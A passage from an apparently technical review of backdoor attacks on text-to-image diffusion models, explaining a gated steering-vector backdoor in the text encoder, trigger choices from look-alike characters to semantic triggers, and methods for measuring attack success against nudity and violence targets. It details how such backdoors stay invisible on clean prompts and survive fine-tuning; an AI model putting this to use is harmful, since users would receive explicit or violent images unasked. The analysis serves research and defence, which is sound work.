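The two attacks that act directly on the text's representation were more reliable than the two that trained the whole U-Net, even though they changed fewer parameters. Some of the gap may come from the test, because each prompt asked only for "a photo of" the trigger, which suits an edit calculated from the trigger phrase alone. The parameter count for personalisation also indicates that Wang and colleagues used the denoiser version, which Huang and colleagues had found to be weaker.

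### The model's code

All the attacks described so far change the model's learned weights. Briglia and colleagues instead added an operation to the code that defines the model. The operation consists of a steering vector and a gate that applies the vector only when the prompt contains the trigger.

The steering vector comes from a comparison between two sets of prompts. In the experiments on image generation, ChatGPT wrote prompts in pairs that were the same except that one of each pair also mentioned the target, nudity or violence. The researchers ran both sets through the text encoder and recorded the internal representation at a chosen layer. If m_A is the mean representation of the prompts with the concept and m_B the mean of those without it, the steering vector is

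s = k · (m_A − m_B)

where k sets the strength. The method builds on work by Arditi and colleagues on language models, which found that a difference of means can identify a direction that controls a behaviour, such as refusing a request.

The backdoored layer then computes

φ̃(x) = φ(x) + T(x) · s

Here x is the sequence of tokens, φ(x) is the layer's normal output, and φ̃(x) is what the next layer receives. The gate T(x) is 1 if the trigger is among the tokens and 0 otherwise.

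A made-up example with two numbers per prompt shows the effect. Let the first number reflect the scene and the second how violent the description is. Three prompts without violence have the representations (1, 0), (3, 1) and (5, 2), with a mean of (3, 1). Their violent counterparts are at (1, 4), (4, 5) and (4, 6), with a mean of (3, 5). The first number differs within two of the pairs, but these accidental differences cancel in the averages. With k = 1, the steering vector is

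s = (3, 5) − (3, 1) = (0, 4)

Now a user enters a new, peaceful prompt whose representation is (5, 1). Without the trigger, the layer passes on (5, 1) + 0 · (0, 4) = (5, 1). With the trigger, it passes on (5, 1) + 1 · (0, 4) = (5, 5), which increases the violence and keeps the scene the same. Briglia and colleagues chose addition because it preserves the scene. A projection that kept only the part of the representation along s would turn (5, 1) into (0, 1) and lose the scene.

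Real representations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the concept is rarely so separate from everything else. The researchers therefore looked for the layer at which prompts with and without the concept were easiest to tell apart. They placed the operation in the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and in both the CLIP and T5 encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. On FLUX, a vision-language model classified 90.5% of the images generated from everyday captions with the trigger as showing nudity, compared with 0.8% without it.

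Unlike most of the weight-based attacks, this design does not change the images the model produces from clean prompts. When T(x) is 0, the layer adds zero, so every later layer receives the same numbers as in the clean model, and the same starting noise gives the same image. (In the actual implementation, the gate's output without the trigger is not exactly zero, but it is small enough to disappear in the computer's rounding.) Comparing the two models' images therefore cannot reveal the gate, however many clean prompts are tested. The utility loss of Struppek and colleagues and the penalty in EvilEdit only keep the model close to its former behaviour, so a careful enough comparison may reveal a change. A new vocabulary entry of the kind that Huang and colleagues added also has no effect on clean prompts, because the model uses it only when the trigger is in the prompt.

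Ordinary fine-tuning also leaves the gate and the steering vector unchanged, because it adjusts only the values that the code marks as trainable. The gate contains no such values, and the model stores the steering vector as a constant. In a weight-based attack, by contrast, the backdoor is stored in the kind of values that fine-tuning changes.

This does not guarantee that the backdoor keeps its full effect, because fine-tuning can change the layers after the gate, which determine what image a shifted representation produces. People usually don't train the text encoder, so a large change there is less likely, but they often train the denoiser. Unlike a backdoor in the weights, this one also depends on the altered code, so a user who loads the same weights with the official model definition removes it.

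The attacker doesn't need to train the model but must get the victim to run the altered model definition. A defender can inspect that code, although almost none of the reviewers in the researchers' own test recognised the addition.

### Characters, words and meanings

An attacker wants the trigger to work whenever it is meant to, and only then. Accidental activation harms people at random and reveals the backdoor.

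A look-alike character is easy to overlook and almost never appears in an English prompt by chance. Struppek and colleagues used such characters in most of their experiments, and Briglia and colleagues used one for image generation. However, somebody has to get the character into the prompt. A program can also scan prompts for characters from other alphabets, as Struppek and colleagues point out, though this would not catch emojis or acronyms. Cyrillic letters are normal in Russian prompts, and whether such a prompt accidentally activates a backdoor with a Cyrillic trigger would depend on how the encoder splits its words into tokens.

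If the trigger is an ordinary word, the attacker doesn't have to get it into the prompt, because users type it on their own. A filter that looks for odd characters won't catch it either. Briglia and colleagues used common nouns as triggers in attacks on models that answer questions about pictures. But the more common the trigger word, the sooner somebody notices the backdoor. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every 10,000 ordinary prompts. A company that tests a model with 10,000 typical prompts has a 63% chance of including the phrase at least once. If the phrase appears in one of every million prompts, the chance is about 1%. A phrase of several words can be rare even when each word is common, which makes it attractive to an attacker, as long as the separate words don't also activate the backdoor.

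The location of the backdoor also affects whether words similar to the trigger activate it. Briglia and colleagues' gate checks for a particular token, so a synonym does not activate it. When the backdoor is in learned or edited weights, the boundary is gradual, and related words can activate it too. This is why Zhai and colleagues' model turned a puppy into a kitten, why Dai and colleagues' triggers sometimes worked through related nouns, and why EvilEdit needs its protected list.

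Sentence structure can also serve as a trigger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe an attack called IBA that trains the text encoder to respond to a certain arrangement of words. The prompt contains no suspicious word, but any user who happens to use that arrangement can set off the backdoor. Rephrasing the prompt removes the trigger.

*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, February 2026) introduces SemBD, an attack triggered by the meaning of the prompt. The trigger is a combination of subject, action, object and scene. If the trigger were a gardener watering roses in a greenhouse, "roses in a greenhouse being watered by a gardener" should also activate the backdoor. SemBD changes the same key and value matrices as EvilEdit, but does so by training them to produce, for paraphrases of the trigger, the keys and values that a frozen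 clean model computes for the target.

A limited set of paraphrases can cover many others because prompts with the same meaning have similar encodings. The researchers compared 11 versions of one sentence in a clean model and found that the encodings were close together, and that the values the cross-attention layers computed from them were even closer. Mathematically, if two encodings differ by at most ε, their keys differ by at most ε · ‖W_k‖, where ‖W_k‖ measures the size of the matrix that computes the keys. The same kind of bound holds for the values, so a small difference between encodings has a limited effect on what the denoiser receives.

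A trigger defined by meaning leaves defenders no fixed string to find, and users can set off the backdoor in their own words. Chen, Jiang and colleagues report a success rate of 100% on their test sets. But a region of meanings has no sharp boundary, so a prompt about a gardener in a greenhouse, with no roses and no watering, might also activate the backdoor. To reduce this risk, SemBD includes a second loss that penalises any difference between the backdoored and clean models' keys and values for fragments of the trigger sentences. Longer fragments matter most because they contain nearly the whole meaning.

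That loss covers incomplete versions of the trigger, but not complete sentences with a slightly different meaning. For example, "a florist watering tulips in a greenhouse" is not a fragment of the example above, but its encoding may be close to the trigger's. If the target were nudity or violence, such prompts would be the most likely to activate the backdoor by accident, and the most useful to a tester who suspects what the trigger is about.

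## How is attack success measured?

The success rates in the previous sections are hard to compare because each research group chose its own prompts, judge and definition of success. Even a clean model sometimes produces nudity or violence, so a measurement also has to separate what the backdoor adds from what would have appeared anyway.

### Success rate and clean rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images generated with the trigger that a judge counts as showing the target. The clean rate is the share of baseline images that the same judge counts. The effect of the attack is the difference between the two, in percentage points:

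increase = ASR − clean rate

In the experiments of Briglia and colleagues, the ASR for nudity on Ring-A-Bell, a set of 44 prompts, was 75.0% for both Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. The clean rates were 18.2% and 13.6%, so the trigger added 56.8 points on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 61.4 on FLUX. The ASR can overstate a backdoor's effect by much more than this. If a clean model produced nudity for 70% of a set of suggestive prompts, an ASR of 75% would mean that the backdoor had added only 5 points.

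When the target is a zebra or a patch in the corner, the clean rate is practically zero, so the ASR is enough by itself to measure success. Much of the earlier research used such targets.

A backdoor can add nudity only to images that would not have shown it anyway, so the clean rate limits the possible increase. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the clean rate for the Ring-A-Bell prompts was 22.7%, so the largest possible increase was 77.3 percentage points. With the trigger, the ASR was 77.3%, an increase of 54.5 points, or about 71% of the maximum. This percentage is useful for comparing prompt sets with very different clean rates.

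### Two models, two kinds of prompt

A full experiment has four cells: the clean and the backdoored model, each with and without the trigger. Here is a made-up example in which the judge looks for nudity:

| | Clean prompt | Same prompt with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 2% | 12% |
| Backdoored model | 5% | 80% |

The 2% is how often the unaltered model produces nudity without the trigger. With the trigger, the same model's rate is 12%, so the extra 10 points must be due to the trigger's wording. The altered model's rate is 5% without the trigger, so the alteration has made nudity slightly more common even on ordinary prompts. Its 80% rate with the trigger is the attack success rate (ASR).

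Subtracting 2 from 80 gives an increase of 78 points, but not all of it depends on the hidden link between trigger and target. The part that needs both the altered model and the trigger is

(80 − 12) − (5 − 2) = 65 points

This sum treats the separate effects as if they simply added up, which becomes inaccurate when rates are close to 0% or 100%.

Researchers most easily leave out the test of the clean model on prompts that contain the trigger. An ordinary word used as a trigger has its own meaning, and a word such as "beach" could raise the rate of nudity in any model. A look-alike character from another alphabet needs the same check, because it also changes the tokens that the clean model receives. The clean model's picture may then lose whatever the altered word contributed or pick up associations from the other alphabet.

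Briglia and colleagues' trigger replaces one letter of a common preposition with its Cyrillic look-alike, but they report no results for a clean model given prompts with this change. The swap is very unlikely to explain a rise from 0.8% to 90.5%, as on FLUX with everyday captions, because a preposition carries little of a prompt's meaning. It could matter more for prompts that are already close to nudity. Results for the backdoored model with clean prompts are less necessary in their case, because their gate adds nothing without the trigger, so the images must match the clean model's.

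Chen, Jiang and colleagues developed SemBD, an attack triggered by the meaning of a sentence, and compared a backdoored model with a clean one. They give no attack success rate for the clean model, but its CLIP score on triggered prompts was 9.63, compared with 28.16 for the backdoored model. This suggests that the trigger sentences do not produce the target without the backdoor.

Starting all four cells from the same random noise helps because differences between the images then come from the model or the prompt, and a researcher can count how many individual images changed.

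### Who decides what an image shows

NudeNet is a detector with 18 labels for body parts. *SafeVision* (2025), a paper on image filters, counts an image as unsafe if NudeNet's nudity score exceeds 0.5. Briglia and colleagues instead counted NudeNet's detections for each label, subtracted the count without the trigger from the count with it, and divided by the number of images.

The result is given in detections per image, not as a success rate. On FLUX, at the chosen attack strength, detections of the most common label rose by 1.09 per image. This can exceed one because a picture can contain several people. The increases for the five listed labels add up to 1.63. One of these labels is for a covered body part, so a detection does not always mean nudity. The count shows which kinds of content increased, but not how many images were affected.

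For their main results, Briglia and colleagues used InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures. They asked it whether each image contained the target content (nudity or violence) and told it to answer with one word. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of yes answers. This method works for any target that has a name, but the result depends on how InstructBLIP interprets that name. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) gave its judge a more specific question, which listed what counts as nudity or sexually explicit content.

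Lapid and Dubin counted an image from their ControlNet attack as a success if an NSFW classifier assigned it a probability above 0.7 and its CLIP embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with that of the target picture. The second condition excludes explicit images unrelated to the poisoned examples. It suits an attack meant to reproduce one fixed picture, but not a backdoor that adds nudity to whatever the user asked for, because most of those images would look nothing like a single reference picture.

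Violence is harder to judge than nudity because people disagree about what counts as violent. NudeNet does not detect violence, so *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025) added Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images in general. One detector in the *SafeVision* comparison has 18 labels for scenes such as fights, fires and car crashes, but only three of them count as real-life violence. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) uses a written definition that covers extreme violence or blood, for example in scenes of war, death or torture.

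The prompts that Briglia and colleagues used to construct their violence vector cover a wider range, adding weapons, fighting, blood or a screaming person to an otherwise peaceful description. A picture of someone screaming in a studio would match what the attack was built to produce but fail the written definition, and InstructBLIP might classify it either way. A violence ASR therefore depends partly on how well the attacker's idea of violence matches the judge's criteria.

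Briglia and colleagues do not report how often InstructBLIP misjudges nudity or violence. The clean rates are a partial check, because every false alarm on a harmless picture raises them. With more than 10,000 everyday captions, InstructBLIP found nudity in less than 1% of the clean images from each of the three models, and violence in about 0.1% or less, so false alarms on ordinary pictures can't explain success rates of 90%. But the clean rates don't measure how often InstructBLIP overlooks violence that is there, and they can't rule out extra false alarms on triggered images, for example if the steering distorts people's bodies.

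Problems also arise when the same classifier is used both to develop a method and to evaluate it. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* warns that using NudeNet both to guide a safety method and to evaluate it can bias the results, and adds two independent evaluators. Lapid and Dubin's study has a similar weakness because they used the same success test to decide when to stop training and to calculate the final score. The final test images were new, but any consistent error in the classifier affected both stages.

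One of the two extra judges in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* was GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. GPT-4o declined to score some unsafe images, and the researchers counted every refusal as an unsafe image. This is a cautious choice when testing a safety method, because it can only make the method look worse, but in a test of a backdoor it could inflate the ASR. A backdoor study that uses such a judge needs to report the number of refusals separately for images generated with and without the trigger.

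### The choice of prompts

Briglia and colleagues used four prompt sets. They kept only prompts that contain the word in which they hid the trigger:

| Prompt set | Prompts used | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 10,481 | Captions of everyday photographs |
| VISU | 1,600 | The harmless descriptions in a dataset made for removing NSFW concepts from models |
| MMA-Diffusion, purified | 463 | Attack prompts in a sanitised version, with "a photo of" added at the start |
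| Ring-A-Bell | 44 | Prompts from a paper on how reliably concept removal works |

COCO prompts are the closest to those of a user who wants nothing explicit. The clean rate for nudity on them was 0.3% to 0.8%, depending on the model. Briglia and colleagues describe the Ring-A-Bell prompts as safe too, yet the clean rate for nudity on them was 22.7% with Stable Diffusion 2.1. The clean rate for violence on the same prompts was 0.0% for all three models, so the judge was not flagging every image. The most likely explanation for the high nudity rate is that some of the prompts still suggest nudity without naming it, although false alarms on bare skin may contribute.

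The choice of prompt set can change the conclusion. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the attack success rate (ASR) for nudity was 77.3% with Ring-A-Bell prompts, which were already close to the target, and 19.3% with COCO captions. The COCO result shows what would happen to most users who entered the trigger by accident.

An average over several prompt sets depends on how the sets are weighted. COCO supplies 83% of the 12,588 prompts, so if all the images are pooled, the result mostly reflects COCO. Averaging the four sets' rates equally gives each Ring-A-Bell prompt as much weight as 238 COCO captions.

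Two results labelled "VISU" may come from opposite kinds of prompt, so the name of a set is not enough to identify the prompts. Briglia and colleagues took only benign prompts from VISU. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) uses 5,000 VISU prompts, with three images for each, to test whether a model stays safe.

Tests of safety methods often use I2P, a set of about 4,700 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. In *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning*, NudeNet found nudity in 15.93% of the images that unmodified Stable Diffusion made from a subset of I2P. A backdoor tested on those prompts would have a baseline nudity rate dozens of times higher than one tested on COCO captions.

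Researchers can also tune an attack to the test prompts without intending to. Briglia and colleagues chose the strength of the steering vector by experiment, and the search they report used the MMA-Diffusion prompts, which are also one of the four test sets. The results on the other three sets better indicate how the attack performs on new prompts.

### How much can 44 images show?

An ASR of 75% on 44 prompts corresponds to 33 successes if there is one image per prompt. A different sample of 44 similar prompts would probably give a slightly different number. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty and works well for small samples. For an observed share p among n images, it is

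( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.75 and n = 44, z²/n is 0.087. The middle of the interval is (0.75 + 0.044) / 1.087 = 0.730. The part after the ± sign is 1.96 × 0.069 = 0.135, and dividing by 1.087 gives 0.124. The interval therefore runs from about 61% to 85%.

The clean rate has the same problem. The 22.7% on Stable Diffusion 2.1 is 10 images out of 44, with a confidence interval of 13% to 37%. Even a result of 0 out of 44 is compatible with a true rate of up to 8%. FLUX's 90.5% on the 10,481 COCO captions is much more precise, with an interval of about ±0.6 percentage points.

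Small differences on Ring-A-Bell mean very little. FLUX's increase was 4.6 points larger than Stable Diffusion 3.5's, but their ASRs were identical. The gap came from a difference of two images in their clean rates, which were 6 out of 44 for FLUX and 8 out of 44 for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

Briglia and colleagues also report two figures for what appears to be the same measurement. The violence ASR on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the MMA-Diffusion prompts is 78.8% in their main results and 76.5% in their test of different strengths. The difference is about 11 images out of 463, which is within sampling error, so it may come from a second run with different random noise.

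Images generated from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together because they share the same scene, so they add less information than the same number of images from different prompts. The Wilson interval, which assumes independent images, would be too narrow here. A simple remedy is to calculate a success rate for each prompt and then measure how much these rates vary.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

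The interval does not include errors by the judge. Two numbers describe these errors. Sensitivity is the share of images with the target that the judge recognises, and specificity is the share of images without it that the judge correctly passes. They determine the rate that a study observes:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives

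true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that a judge of nudity has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. These numbers are invented, but the observed rates can be those for Stable Diffusion 3.5 on Ring-A-Bell. The corrected ASR is

(0.75 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.70 / 0.85 = 82.4%

The same calculation lowers the clean rate from 18.2% to 15.5%, and the increase grows from about 57 to 67 points. If the judge's error rates are the same with and without the trigger, its mistakes always shrink the measured increase, here to 85% of the corrected value.

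Correcting for the judge's errors could change the attack success rate (ASR) substantially for violence. If a judge detected only 60% of violent images, an attack that worked every time would have an observed ASR of 60%. A weaker attack tested with a better judge could score higher.

To use the formula, researchers need the judge's error rates on the kind of image they are testing, and rates measured on photographs may not apply to generated pictures. It is better to have several people label a random sample from each of the four cells, using a written definition and without knowing which model made each picture. Their disagreements would also show how clear the definition is. Sampling error in these labels adds uncertainty to the corrected rate that the formula does not include.

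### What happens without the trigger

A backdoor also has to leave the images from clean prompts unaffected, and researchers usually test this with averages over thousands of captions. FID, the image-quality score in the earlier comparisons, depends heavily on the test set-up. Clean Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 16.16 in the EvilEdit experiments but 24.49 in those of Chen, Jiang and colleagues. This difference is larger than most of the changes the backdoors caused, so an FID is meaningful only when compared with the clean model's score in the same experiment.

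The CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its prompt. It is the cosine similarity between their embeddings, often multiplied by 100. In Chen, Jiang and colleagues' comparison, the clean model scored 26.44 on clean prompts and SemBD 25.32. The syntax-triggered attack IBA scored only 15.85, and its FID was about twice the clean model's, so a user would probably notice that something was wrong.

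LPIPS compares two pictures in a way that approximates human perception. Researchers give the clean and the backdoored model the same prompt and the same starting noise, then measure how different the results look. A value of 0 means no difference. LPIPS can detect changes in a model that FID and the CLIP score may miss because its pictures are still good and fit the prompt.

None of these measures detects nudity or violence. If a backdoored model drew nudity for one clean prompt in 200, its FID and average CLIP score would barely change. The judge of nudity or violence therefore needs to examine the images from clean prompts too.

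An evaluation also has to test prompts that are nearly triggers. Chen, Jiang and colleagues define the false trigger rate as how often prompts with only part of the trigger's meaning activate the backdoor. In one test, with a loss that penalises activation by fragments of the trigger, this rate was 3.0% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5.7% on SDXL. Without that loss, the rates were 78% and 81%. The ASR was 100% in both cases, so measuring it alone would have missed these false activations.

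The low figures are for the kind of fragments the loss was designed to protect. The researchers also tested complete sentences missing one element of the trigger, with 100 prompts of each type. On SDXL, the backdoor activated on 37.8% of prompts missing the subject, 30.0% of those missing the scene, and none of those missing the object. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the highest rate was 17.8%. Unrelated prompts never activated it. The targets were harmless, but if a nudity backdoor behaved the same way, many people who never entered the full trigger would see explicit images. An average over all near-trigger prompts would hide the high rates for some types.

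A text-encoder backdoor can also damage prompts that do not activate it. Chen and Zhu, whose measurements of shifted embeddings the first section described, checked whether the pictures changed as well. They wrote 120 prompts that named the target style or something close to it, by combining 20 subjects with six descriptions of the style. Another 120 prompts used neutral words such as "photo". For each prompt x, they generated one image with the clean model and one with the backdoored model, from the same noise, and calculated

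Δs(x) = s(x, backdoored image) − s(x, clean image)

where s is the CLIP score from an encoder that nobody had altered. A negative value means that the backdoored model followed the prompt less well.

Earlier work had found only a small drop in the average score, from about 0.30 to 0.28. When the target was black-and-white photography, scores for some prompts near the target fell by as much as 0.10, or about a third, while scores for the neutral prompts hardly changed. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

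With a dog as the target, the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu argue that the worst-affected prompts still suffered, but their figures offer little support for this. At the 5% quantile, the drop was 0.026 for dog-related prompts and 0.023 for unrelated ones, and at the 1% quantile it was slightly larger for the unrelated ones.

Nobody has shown whether nudity behaves more like the style or the dog in this respect. A test that counts only unwanted appearances of the target would also miss cases where the model fails to produce the target when asked, such as returning a colour picture for a black-and-white prompt.

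### BackdoorDM's common scoring

In BackdoorDM, Lin and colleagues reran nine attacks under shared conditions. Most of the text-to-image attacks used Stable Diffusion 1.5, the same collection of training images and the same test captions. Lin and colleagues note that most of their scores can be compared only between attacks with the same type of target.

GPT-4o is the main judge. For the attack success rate (ASR), it answers yes or no to whether the target is in the picture. For the preservation rate, it lists everything else in the prompt, turns each item into a question and reports the percentage of yes answers. "Three black dogs", for example, becomes separate questions about whether there is a dog, whether there are three and whether they are black. For accuracy, it applies the same method to clean prompts, with questions that cover the entire description.

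The preservation rate adds something that the ASR leaves out. These are the results for attacks that were meant to replace a dog with a cat. They include a second ASR from an image classifier with a fixed list of labels:

| Attack | ASR (classifier) | ASR (GPT-4o) | Rest of prompt preserved | LPIPS on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling the Artist | 95.4% | 96.8% | 5.5% | 0.17 |
| BadT2I | 24.8% | 40.3% | 82.2% | 0.21 |
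| Personalisation, new vocabulary entry | 76.3% | 88.7% | 30.3% | 0.01 |
| Personalisation, retrained denoiser | 43.3% | 51.3% | 60.2% | 0.59 |
| EvilEdit | 37.1% | 61.1% | 85.3% | 0.18 |

Rickrolling the Artist had the highest ASR, but its images omitted nearly everything else in the prompt, as expected, since the version tested here replaces the whole prompt with a hidden description. EvilEdit put a cat in the picture less often but usually kept the rest of the scene. For nudity, the preservation rate would distinguish a model that always returns the same kind of explicit picture from one that adds nudity to the scene the user described. Briglia and colleagues say their method adds nudity to the described scene, but they support this with sample images rather than measurements.

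The two judges' success rates differed most for EvilEdit, by 24 points. If both judged the same images, they gave different verdicts on at least 24% of them. EvilEdit ranked below the retrained denoiser with the classifier as judge, but above it with GPT-4o. Lin and colleagues attribute such differences to the classifier's fixed labels, which often do not match the target. EvilEdit's own paper reported a 100% success rate, also using a pretrained classifier, so the lower figures here reflect a different target and more varied prompts as well as the choice of judge.

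BackdoorDM has no nudity or violence targets, and its scoring would need changes to cover them. GPT-4o would refuse to judge some of the images, and because it both writes and answers the questions, an error about the target could affect both steps. The main results tables also omit the clean model. Accuracy on clean prompts was about 83% to 84% for four of the five attacks above, but without the clean model's accuracy, readers can't tell how much of the roughly 16% error rate was due to the backdoor.

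### What a comparable result must report

- The rate of the target in all four cells, from the same prompts and the same starting noise.
- The exact prompts, how the researchers selected them, and the number of images per prompt.
- The judge, its question or threshold, a written definition of the target, and the number of refusals.
- The judge's sensitivity and specificity on a sample of the generated images that people have labelled.
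- An interval for every rate, and the variation between repeated runs of the attack.
- How much of the original scene remains in triggered images.
- FID, CLIP score and LPIPS on clean prompts, next to the clean model's values where these exist.
- Separate results for prompts close to the trigger and prompts close to the target.

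## How do success rates compare across Stable Diffusion and FLUX?

Briglia and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They put the same kind of backdoor, targeting nudity and violence, into Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, and used one judge for all the images. FLUX.1 had by far the highest success rates on everyday prompts, but they had set the backdoor's strength eight times as high on FLUX.1 as on the other two models. In the one test at equal strength, FLUX.1 had the lowest success rate.

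### Nudity and violence on three models

These tests use the steering-vector backdoor inside the text encoders and the four prompt sets described earlier. InstructBLIP again answered a yes-or-no question about each image. The table shows the percentage of yes answers, first for clean prompts (the clean rate) and then for the same prompts with the trigger (the ASR).

| Model | Prompts | Nudity, clean rate | Nudity, ASR | Violence, clean rate | Violence, ASR |
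|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | MMA-Diffusion | 2.4 | 68.0 | 0.0 | 78.8 |
| | Ring-A-Bell | 22.7 | 77.3 | 0.0 | 72.7 |
| | COCO | 0.3 | 19.3 | 0.1 | 27.0 |
| | VISU | 0.4 | 19.6 | 0.2 | 29.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | MMA-Diffusion | 7.8 | 71.9 | 0.4 | 87.5 |
| | Ring-A-Bell | 18.2 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| | COCO | 0.6 | 46.9 | 0.0 | 52.4 |
| | VISU | 0.7 | 48.1 | 0.1 | 76.8 |
| FLUX.1 | MMA-Diffusion | 7.8 | 95.7 | 0.0 | 99.6 |
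| | Ring-A-Bell | 13.6 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 95.5 |
| | COCO | 0.8 | 90.5 | 0.0 | 91.4 |
| | VISU | 0.6 | 90.1 | 0.1 | 89.4 |

Adding the trigger to ordinary prompts from COCO captions raised the nudity rate from 0.3% to 19.3% on Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 0.6% to 46.9% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and from 0.8% to 90.5% on FLUX.1. With more than 10,000 captions, gaps this wide can't be due to chance in the choice of prompts. The nudity rates on VISU were almost the same.

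The models differ much less on prompts that are already close to nudity. On Ring-A-Bell, the ASR for nudity was 77.3% on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 75.0% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, a difference of one image out of 44. On the MMA-Diffusion prompts, the trigger added 65.6 points on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 64.1 on Stable Diffusion 3.5. On FLUX.1, the increase exceeded 85 points in seven of the eight combinations but was 61.4 points for nudity on Ring-A-Bell, although Briglia and colleagues write that the increases exceed 85 points across datasets.

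Violence had a higher ASR than nudity in ten of the twelve rows. The widest gap was on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with VISU prompts, where ASR was 76.8% for violence and 48.1% for nudity. Some of the difference may come from the judge, since its error rates for the two targets are unknown.

### Do richer text encoders strengthen the attack?

Briglia and colleagues suggest that more expressive text encoders may amplify the steering vector. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses only CLIP, while the other two models also use T5 and had higher success rates on everyday captions.

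The comparison between Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 gives this idea some support, because the backdoor had the same nominal strength in both. On COCO captions, the newer model's ASR was 28 points higher for nudity and 25 points higher for violence. But the two models also have different denoisers and training images. Stable Diffusion 3.5 also has three text encoders, and Briglia and colleagues steered both the CLIP and T5 encoders, so the backdoor had more ways to influence the picture. Steering only the CLIP encoders, and then only T5, would help separate these explanations, but the researchers report no such test.

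The encoders are a poor explanation for the much larger gap between Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. *TWIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists two encoders for FLUX.1, CLIP-L and T5-XXL. Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 both use these two and a second CLIP encoder, CLIP-G. Stable Diffusion 3.5's nudity rate on COCO captions was about half that of FLUX.1, but it should have been at least as high if richer text encoding were the main cause of the gap.

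### Strength and the ranking

The steering vector is s = k · (m_A − m_B), where m_A is the average prompt with the target and m_B is the average prompt without it. A strength of k = 1 moves m_B onto m_A, while k = 8 makes the shift eight times as long, which takes it far beyond where prompts about the target normally lie.

Briglia and colleagues used a strength of k = 1 for both Stable Diffusion models and k = 8 for FLUX.1. When they also tested FLUX.1 at k = 1 on the MMA-Diffusion prompts, only 18.1% of the images showed nudity. With the same strength and prompts, the rate was 68.0% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 71.9% for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Without the trigger, 7.8% of FLUX.1's images showed nudity, so the backdoor added about 10 percentage points, compared with about 65 for each of the other models. The paper's appendix attributes the difference to FLUX.1's "higher robustness" to the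 injected direction, which is hard to reconcile with the main text's suggestion that FLUX.1's text encoders amplify the attack.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 both use the text encoders CLIP-L and T5-XXL, which developers usually take ready-made and leave unchanged. If both models contain the same copies, the same prompts give the same steering vector at the same layer, and k = 8 steers those two encoders eight times as strongly as k = 1. FLUX.1's resistance at k = 1 must then come from another difference between the models, such as how its denoiser uses the encodings or the absence of a steered CLIP-G.

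The full set of strengths that the researchers tried on the MMA-Diffusion prompts shows how much the choice matters. All the numbers are attack success rates in percent:

| Strength k | FLUX.1, nudity | Stable Diffusion 2.1, violence | Stable Diffusion 3.5, violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | – | 3.4 | – |
| 1 | 18.1 | 76.5 | 87.5 |
| 2 | 65.4 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| 4 | 93.5 | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| 6 | – | 91.4 | – |
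| 8 | 95.7 | 50.8 | 99.4 |
| 15 | 97.4 | – | 98.9 |

The strength chosen for FLUX.1 lies where the success rate has levelled off. Doubling k from 4 to 8 raised the rate by only 2.2 points, and NudeNet's most common detection rose by 1.09 per image at both settings. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, k = 1 lies where the success rate climbs fastest, from 3.4% at k = 0.5 to 100% at k = 2. The main results therefore compare an attack on FLUX.1 that was close to its maximum success rate with one on Stable Diffusion 2.1 that was not.

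This may also explain why the rate on Stable Diffusion 2.1 fell from 68.0% on MMA-Diffusion prompts to 19.3% on COCO prompts, while the rate on FLUX.1 barely changed. A push just strong enough to work on suggestive prompts could fail on most prompts for everyday subjects such as kitchens and buses, where a stronger push would still work. Briglia and colleagues varied the strength only on the MMA-Diffusion prompts, so the rate for Stable Diffusion 2.1 on COCO captions at k = 2 is unknown.

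They stopped at k = 1 on the Stable Diffusion models because, they write, higher values mainly damage the picture and do not substantially increase the target content. They may be right about the damage, but they give no quality score at each strength, and their only sample images at different strengths come from FLUX.1. Their claim about the target content doesn't fit their own results for violence. Going from k = 1 to k = 2 raised the success rate by 23.5 points on Stable Diffusion 2.1, or about 109 more images out of 463, and by 11 points on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

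For FLUX.1, the researchers describe k = 8 as the smallest value that consistently produced the target with acceptable image quality. If they had instead chosen the smallest tested strength with an ASR of at least 90% for all three models, they would have used k = 4 for FLUX.1 and k = 2 for both versions of Stable Diffusion. FLUX.1 would then have had the lowest ASR, at 93.5%, compared with 100% and 98.7% for the two versions of Stable Diffusion. This comparison is rough because the FLUX.1 results are for nudity and the Stable Diffusion results are for violence. The researchers did not publish a full curve for the same target on all three models.

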